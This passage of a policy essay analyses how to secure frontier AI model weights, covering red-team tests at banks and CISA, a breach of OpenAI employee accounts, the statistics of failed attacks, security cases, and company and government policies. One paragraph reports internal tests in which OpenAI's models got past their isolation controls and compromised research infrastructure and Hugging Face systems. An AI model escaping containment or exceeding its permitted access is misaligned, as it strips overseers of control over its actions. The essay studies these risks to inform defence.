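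TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank published in 2018, works similarly. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required the most important financial firms to take such a test at least every three years. Under the detailed rules, the attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and testers and defenders then review the attack together.

### What testers found at banks

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* reports that testers used 469 tactics successfully in 13 CBEST tests in 2025, or about 36 per test. The count leaves out failed tactics, so it isn't a success rate, and a successful tactic may be as minor as collecting employees' names.

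Testers most often imitated attackers such as highly capable states, organized criminals and malicious insiders, but the weaknesses they exploited were mostly ordinary. Firms had unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords saved in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that didn't check who was calling. Some firms had too few barriers inside their networks, and some were poor at detecting data leaving them, the weakness that would matter most to a developer guarding model weights.

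The regulators matched each finding to an item in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a shorter and more general guide than SP 800-53. The published lists covered all of these weaknesses, so the results are weak evidence that state attackers can beat good controls and much stronger evidence that firms often apply the controls badly. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* points out that banks are among the most heavily regulated institutions in the world. Years of audits still hadn't removed the problems. Testers search for the one badly configured server, which an assessor checking a random sample can easily miss.

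The firms rated themselves more favorably in a separate exercise on how well they collect and use intelligence about threats, scoring themselves above target in every area.

### CISA's attacks on American organizations

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also tests organizations by attacking them, usually at their request, and sometimes publishes the results without naming them. Five of these organizations appear below.

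| Year | Organization | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (test) | Large critical infrastructure organization | Lasting access across several sites, but not to the most sensitive business systems |
| 2023 (test) | Federal civilian agency | Testers got in and exposed weak prevention and detection |
| 2024 (report) | Critical infrastructure organization | Testers reached a dashboard for controlling industrial equipment |
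| 2026 (report) | Government services organization | Full control of the network, with no effective response |
| 2026 (report) | Water utility | Defenders stopped the first intrusion; testers took full control after starting again from inside |

The organization in the 2022 test had what CISA (2023) called a "mature cyber posture". Multi-factor authentication kept the testers out of one sensitive system. They had a workable plan for reaching a second but ran out of time (AHA, *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening*, 2023), whereas a state would have continued.

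The federal agency is the most relevant case, because US law requires federal agencies to use SP 800-53. The test lasted eight months and simulated a long-term attack by a state, according to Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-193A)* (2024). CISA (2024) found that the agency had too few controls to prevent and detect an attack, handled its logs poorly, and relied too much on recognizing the signs of known attacks. Bureaucracy and scattered teams also hindered the defenders. CISA didn't publish the agency's earlier security assessments, so outsiders can't tell whether assessors missed these problems or reported them to managers who did nothing.

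Testing can also create risks. WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) explains that in the test CISA reported in November 2024, the testers got in through something another company had left behind after an earlier security assessment.

CISA ran the two tests reported in August 2026 at the same time and with nearly identical methods, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), so their results are useful to compare. The water utility's defenders isolated the affected machines within minutes. The other organization didn't know about the intrusion until CISA told it, according to Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026). eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that this organization had received alerts, so presumably nobody recognized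 what they meant. An assessor who checked only whether the alert software worked might have recorded the same favorable finding at both.

These five cases do not show how often American organizations would fail such a test. Most of the organizations asked to be tested, perhaps because they were already worried, and CISA chooses which results to publish.

A test can also make an organization safer. At the federal agency, the testers spent a second phase working with the staff and suggested ways to detect intruders by their behavior instead of by known signs. According to CISA, they then evaluated the agency's improvements. An old test result is therefore a poor guide to current security, because the organization may since have fixed the flaws that testers found and introduced others.

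### The Hacktron breach of OpenAI

In the Hacktron break-in on July 25, 2026, three researchers took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, which gave them access to OpenAI's internal code repositories. To prove this without reading anything sensitive, they submitted a proposed change to the company's main codebase, according to *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026). CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reports that they reached the code less than 72 hours after their first discovery.

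Three researchers who breached OpenAI's systems spent under $3,000 on AI use and received a $6,500 bounty, according to Kanchwala in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*. They worked for three days, so their resources were roughly those of an OC2 operation, the second-weakest class on RAND's scale, although the budget leaves out the value of their skill and time. Outside assessors have reportedly placed OpenAI at or just below SL3, the level that should stop much stronger attackers. The breach doesn't necessarily contradict that rating, because RAND's security levels apply to model weights, which the researchers didn't report reaching. But a company's code can contain many of its algorithmic insights, so a spy with the same access could have done serious damage.

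In November, OpenAI raised its top bug bounty for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). The higher reward should attract more researchers, but an unclaimed bounty is still weak evidence of security because nobody knows how many people looked or how hard they tried. Someone who found a way to the model weights might also sell it to a state instead of reporting it, since a state could easily pay more.

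### What a failed attack shows

Suppose every attempt on a system has the same chance, p, of succeeding, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that n failures leave open, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 failures, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095, or about 10%.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
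|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single test in which the testers fail to break in is weak evidence of security. A bank that takes a threat-led test every three years would need about 90 years to complete 30, and it would have replaced its systems many times by then.

Even a 10% success rate is not very reassuring, because ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

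AI may make many attempts affordable. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models, alongside its own staff, to attack its defenses. But 30 attempts by copies of the same model aren't independent, because the copies will tend to look in the same places and overlook the same flaws. The same is true of one human team using its usual methods 30 times.

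The calculation also applies only to attackers like the testers. Suppose a government thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak against ordinary criminals. The testers would get into a strong system 10% of the time and into a weak one 80% of the time. If they fail, the chance that the system is strong rises from 50% to:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

Now suppose the government wants to know about an OC5 operation instead. A system that is weak against OC5 may still be very hard for commercial testers to enter. If they would get in 20% of the time when it is weak and 10% when it is strong, their failure raises the chance that it is strong only to:

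0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

The percentages are invented to illustrate the principle that a failed attack is informative only if the testers would probably have succeeded against a system with the weakness in question. A successful attack is informative even if the testers have few resources, because a major state can get into any system that a small team with $3,000 can.

### Giving testers a head start

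Commercial testers are less capable than a state, but they can partly compensate by starting with access to the system. At the water utility, the defenders stopped the first intrusion, so CISA switched to an "assumed breach" test, in which the testers are given initial access. A developer can use the same method to simulate attacks that its testers couldn't carry out. For example, it can give them control of an office computer to simulate a successful zero-day attack, or have an engineer act as a coerced insider and try to export the weights without a second approval.

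The chance of a theft is roughly the chance that the attacker gets inside, multiplied by the chance that it then reaches the weights and gets them out. If the developer assumes that a top intelligence service will always get inside, the first probability is 1, and the tests need to measure only the second. This makes sensible use of limited testing time and also shows whether supposedly independent barriers fail together. But the testers are still weaker than the state at each later barrier, and the state might have another zero-day for one of them. The developer can repeat the tests with each barrier switched off in turn, but this would help only if it thought to include the barrier that the state can defeat.

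Lawful private tests can't reproduce some parts of a state operation. Testers can't threaten an employee's family to find out whether the employee would report it. They need permission from everyone whose systems they attack, so they can't freely tamper with a chipmaker's products or break into an engineer's home network as a spy could. They also have to avoid damaging live systems. Even CISA's eight-month test was short compared with an OC5 operation, which can last for years. Government hackers of the kind Nevo proposes could use real zero-days, but they couldn't threaten an employee's family either.

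Testing can partly cover distillation. A red team could open customer accounts, collect a model's answers as a rival would, and see how long the developer takes to notice. No test of the developer's systems can measure how close a rival is to independent replication.

### Combining the evidence

Controls are a good baseline. The tests of banks mostly found familiar weaknesses, and a developer can fix weaknesses of that kind, such as passwords kept in spreadsheets, without hiring an expensive red team. Once it has fixed these, testers can spend their time on harder problems, such as whether an administrator can switch off the two-person rule.

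A developer still has to connect the test results to a claim about a particular attacker. One way is to write a security case, which uses evidence to argue that a system is secure enough against a named attacker in a named setting. Engineers borrowed the idea from safety cases. Britain, for example, has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people.

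Suppose a developer claims that no intruder could copy its complete weights over the network within a year. Its security case might rest on three statements:

1. Only machines in a sealed enclave can read the weights.
2. Hardware limits the data leaving the enclave to a rate too low for a full copy.
3. No single person can raise that limit.

Each statement needs different evidence. An assessor can check the list of machines in the first, and an engineer can measure the rate in the second. Testers can check the third by taking over an administrator's account and trying to raise the limit. Outside reviewers then look for gaps in the argument. They might accept all three statements but still object that the claim is too narrow, because somebody could carry the weights out on a drive.

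A security case is more useful than a certificate or a test report alone, because a reader can see which attacker the developer had in mind and which assumption would be most dangerous if wrong. But a bad security case can be worse than none. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case missed the key dangers, largely because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

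Independent reviewers are the main protection against this, if they have enough access and somebody acts on their doubts. FedRAMP's reviewers reported that they lacked confidence in Microsoft's GCC High, but the program authorized it anyway. A developer could also pay one group a bonus for each serious gap it finds in the argument, so that at least some reviewers have a reason to look for gaps.

People who disagree about how to secure model weights often disagree about what would count as proof:

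| Position | What it would accept as proof | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on controls | An independent assessor found every required control in place and working | The finding doesn't depend on who is attacking |
| Rely on tests | Several skilled teams, starting from inside, failed to reach the weights | The testers may share blind spots and are weaker than a state |
| Rely on a security case | Hostile reviewers with full access couldn't break the argument, and tests supported its most doubtful steps | The argument may omit a route that nobody thought of |
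| Trust no defense against OC5 | Nothing available to a private company | It gives a developer no way to tell good security from bad |

The security case is the best of these for judging defenses against a top intelligence service. It treats controls as the minimum and uses tests as evidence. It can support a limited claim, such as that a state would probably need more than a year and the help of at least two employees to steal the weights, but it can't prove that the weights are safe. A government can check the reasoning behind such a claim and compare the claim with what its own spies could do.

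A developer's statement that it passed a red-team test gives outsiders almost nothing to evaluate. They need to know who the testers were, how long they had, what access or information they were given at the start, which targets were off limits, and how far they got. A developer can report all of this without revealing how any attack worked, much as UK regulators do for banks. If it also says what kind of attacker it was trying to stop, readers can at least tell when a test of defenses against criminals is being used as evidence of security against a state.

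## Policies that count on secured weights to prevent proliferation

A developer may convince a government that even a top intelligence service would need more than a year to steal its model's weights. How much this delay helps depends on what the government wants to prevent and whether a rival could get the same capability sooner another way.

### Four meanings of "preventing proliferation"

| Aim | How well securing the weights serves it |
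|---|---|
| Deny a rival an exact copy | Very well, because an exact copy requires the weights |
| Deny a rival any comparable model | Poorly, because distillation and independent replication don't require the weights |
| Delay a comparable model | Well, until the rival succeeds some other way |
| Keep the capability from weaker actors, such as criminals | Well, until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model |

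A developer protecting its investment may care mostly about preventing exact copies, but a government that wants a lasting monopoly on some military use of AI has to keep rivals from getting any comparable model. No amount of weight security can do that.

Unlike states, criminals can't train a frontier model, so they have to steal one, misuse one that a company sells, or wait for somebody to publish one. Security at SL3 might therefore be enough to keep a model from them. But a state that steals the weights could leak them or lose them to another thief, so protecting the weights from states also helps protect them from criminals.

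### The earliest of four dates

A simple model shows how much time security buys. A rival gains a capability on the earliest of four dates:

rival's date = min(theft, distillation, replication, open release)

Securing a model's weights can delay their theft, but it does not affect when some developer openly releases a comparable model by publishing its weights for anyone to download.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival could steal a new model in month 1, distill it by month 9, or replicate it by month 15, and that nobody will publish a comparable model until month 18.

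| Situation | When the rival gains the capability | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| No defenses | Month 1, by theft | 0 |
| Weights secured | Month 9, by distillation | 8 |
| Distillation blocked, weights not secured | Month 1, by theft | 0 |
| Weights secured and distillation blocked | Month 15, by replication | 14 |
| Both defenses, but somebody publishes a comparable model in month 4 | Month 4, by open release | 3 |

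Securing the weights delays proliferation by eight months in this case. Blocking distillation adds six more months if the weights are secure and none if they aren't. Weight security therefore becomes more valuable as companies get better at stopping distillation.

The security also needs to last only until this rival has distilled the model, which it will have done by month 10. Delaying the theft from month 1 to month 6 gains five months, but delaying it from month 10 to month 30 gains nothing against this rival.

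Theft is uncertain, so security delays the rival by less than eight months on average. If an unprotected model has a 50% chance of being stolen in month 1, and the rival otherwise waits until month 9, the rival gets the capability in month 5 on average. If security cuts the chance of theft to 10%, the average becomes month 8.2, a delay of 3.2 months.

A rival can also choose which company to steal from. If two companies have equally good models, and one delays theft until month 12 while the other's weights are still easy to steal in month 2, the rival gets the capability in month 2.

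The calculation leaves out some complications. Distillation transfers some skills much better than others, so the replication date differs by skill. A spy who steals algorithmic insights brings replication forward, even if the weights stay safe. The calculation must also be redone for each new AI model.

### What company policies assume

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on December 2. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Three of its four capability thresholds involve theft:

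| What the model can do | Recommended protection against theft, industry-wide | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
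| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Roughly SL4 | Ambitious security research and monitoring of all important AI development |

Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, write that earlier versions of the policy presented SL4 as the company's own future standard, though a footnote let Anthropic do less if competitors did. Anthropic kept its existing protections when it changed the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep.

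Anthropic argues that if it stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This makes sense if the aim is to deny rivals a comparable capability, because a thief can go to the least secure company. It makes less sense for a company that is ahead, since nobody else has an equally good model to steal. Anthropic does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the research-automation threshold and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise may rarely apply, since US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

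The recommended level of security also seems too low for its stated purpose. At the research-automation threshold, Anthropic wants developers to argue that stolen weights won't make even users backed by top-tier states much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly SL4. But RAND's SL4 is meant to stop OC4 operations, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for an OC5 operation. Anthropic adds that the requirement depends on the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime, so an international agreement could lower it.

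OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the framework was already changing by then.

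A model with those skills is itself a potential insider. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests in which its models got past their isolation controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts open models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore emphasizes containment and monitoring. These measures would also hinder a human thief, but the 2025 framework didn't tie its security controls to RAND's levels, so outsiders can't easily tell which attackers the controls were meant to stop.

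Google DeepMind does use RAND's scale. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended security from about SL2, for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, to about SL4, for models that can fully automate AI research. Like Anthropic, it has said some measures do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A government therefore can't assume any of the three will reach SL4 on its own.

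### What laws and proposals require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer, but the law doesn't set a required level of security. A theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, which a spy copying a model probably wouldn't cause, at least at first.

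In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a stricter rule for the United States in its Advanced AI Framework. A developer would have to report any unauthorized copying of its weights to a government agency within 15 days of discovering it. The government would learn much earlier that a rival had a model, but only if the developer noticed the theft.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must name the attackers their security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, so it has to include states only if the company expects them to attack. The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is already available to download. This exemption follows the earliest-date argument, since guarding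 a model's weights gains nothing once anyone can download a better model.

No US federal law sets a security level for frontier models, but the proposals under discussion would affect several of the four dates. Anthropic's June framework would require developers to run a security program covering insider and outsider threats, and to have testers regularly attack their weights, algorithmic secrets and training systems. Developers would tell the agency what kinds of weakness this testing found and whether they had fixed them. The framework would also create channels for developers to report distillation attacks to the agency and to one another. Amodei has since proposed that auditors use simulated cyberattacks to check how well companies protect their weights (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). He also supports three bills on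 chips, which would mainly delay replication (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

The date of an open release is the hardest for US law to change. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz objects that a bill can't deal with catastrophic risks if it puts expensive requirements on closed laboratories but lets anyone publish any open model. He is right about any danger that an open model can create. But even a bill without the exemption wouldn't bind a developer in China. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), a new Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, drew attention in June for matching models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks.

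Anthropic and Amodei both argue that complying with a federal law shouldn't shield a company from liability. If passing a security assessment made a company immune, it would have little financial reason to do more than the assessment required.

### What a few months are worth

The strongest claim for weight security appears in the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argues that all the money and talent invested in American AI won't matter if China can steal the weights. He is right that an early theft wipes out a lead, but securing a model gives its owner a long lead only if the others of the four dates are also far off. Amodei says the US lead over Chinese models is now rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Anthropic has argued that action on chip smuggling and distillation could extend the lead to 12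 to 24 months, but an early theft would undo that gain too.

Stealing a model's weights is also more dangerous than replicating the model, which takes longer. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and once worked on security at Anthropic, explained why in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. His group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. He argued that someone willing to steal a model is also less likely to take the precautions its developer thinks necessary, such as studying it carefully before giving it important work. A rival that replicates a model has time to learn how it behaves, though it may not use that time well.

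Delay is valuable if somebody uses it. Suppose a model can find a certain set of software flaws, and defenders fix 10% of the remaining ones each month. If a rival gets the model in month 1, defenders will have fixed 10% of the flaws. If it gets the model in month 9, they will have fixed:

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61, or 61%

At 2% a month, defenders would have fixed only 17% of the flaws by month 9. Open-source projects have been slow to patch flaws that Anthropic reported to them, which suggests that the real rate can be low. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which defenders may have a temporary advantage before offensive capabilities become widely available. Weight security helps prolong this period.

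A lead also lets a developer slow down. A developer nine months ahead of its nearest rival can spend a few of those months on safety research without falling behind, but not if the rival can steal each new model in its first month.

### Amodei's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. Deutscher reports that Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal, and moving more than 100 engineers to its safety team. OpenAI said the same day that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

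Postponing training is unusually reliable security while it lasts, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist. Its lasting value depends on how much harder the weights will be to steal when training starts. Replacing a supplier's software removes one source of zero-days, but the measures needed for SL5 would take years, far longer than six weeks.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model to estimate, for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that the training pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress because its other research continues during the pause. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. The group estimates that keeping this up would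 delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

Those figures are fair evidence against the view that the pause slows AI much, but they don't measure security. A pause that delayed progress by only three days and made theft much harder would be well worth it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether this one improved security that much. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, which makes Anthropic the judge of its own security. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished one round of training and moved its computers to the next task. Another replied that Amodei's claim was so public that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

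Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or release when a model crosses certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A binding rule would solve the problem a company faces when it slows down alone. It would also require an official to decide whether a company's security was good enough, which a certificate can't settle. Lifland accepts that the government should have this power, but expects the judgments to be contested and prefers limits on the computing power companies use for AI research.

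The two sides disagree most about how much time is needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland's group thinks reducing the risks that far will take many years, far longer than the American lead will last, so the United States would need an agreement with China. If the group is right, securing the weights can't provide enough time by itself. It could still help during negotiations, since a country that can steal its rival's models has less reason to agree to limits.

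### The costs of guarding weights closely

Critics of relying on weight security worry that it gives governments a false sense of control. An official who believes that only one company has a dangerous capability may put off preparing for others to get it, and may approve a riskier model on the assumption that it will stay in one place. The policies don't justify that confidence. According to Anthropic's changelog, its ASL-3 security standard has not covered any sophisticated or state-compromised insiders since May 2025, though a reader who saw only the name "ASL-3 security" could easily assume that it covered spies.

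Secrecy can also weaken oversight. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version, because some of the information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. This gives a spy fewer people to target, but it also leaves fewer employees who can notice a mistake in the full report and object.

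Outside evaluation conflicts less with securing a model's weights than with protecting algorithmic insights. An evaluator can test a model and read internal reports without being able to copy the weights, just as most researchers can work through an interface. Anthropic's June framework would require evaluators with privileged access to meet security standards. However, an evaluator who understands how a model works has already learned some of the algorithmic insights behind it.

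The more serious objection is that if security works, a few companies or one government may have sole use of an extremely capable model. Anthropic recommends that controls at the research-automation threshold bind even a company's chief executive and its most privileged engineers. Such controls would protect the public from insiders as well as the company from thieves. But they depend on someone outside the company being able to check them, and a government that runs the secure data center could become the more worrying insider.

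Supporters of open models would solve the problem of concentrated power by giving everyone access. That prevents a monopoly, but nobody can undo it if the model turns out to help people make weapons. The concern about concentrated power is therefore a strong argument against trying to deny others a capability permanently, but a much weaker one against protecting a new model for several months while people find out what it can do.

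### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

Others would put more effort into making society harder to harm. In the second half of its June framework, Anthropic proposes biological and cyber defenses that would work "wherever the capability originates". Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences. Governments would stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers and monitor for unfamiliar pathogens. National agencies would prepare to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as they do now, each within a week. Grid and water operators would have spare equipment to replace anything an attack destroyed.

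These defenses work equally well whether an attacker stole a model, distilled it or downloaded it. Some, such as respirators and disease monitoring, also help in a natural pandemic, so they are worth having even if AI never helps anyone make a weapon. That makes them a safer investment than weight security for a government that doubts its estimates of the four dates.

Resilience measures don't replace weight security. Respirators don't stop a rival state from using a stolen model to speed up its weapons research or build better AI. Anthropic admits that plans for resilience are less developed for automated research and for AI systems that escape human control. Stockpiles and monitoring systems also take years to build, so a government that expects weight security to delay proliferation by eight months has to start on them well before the model exists.
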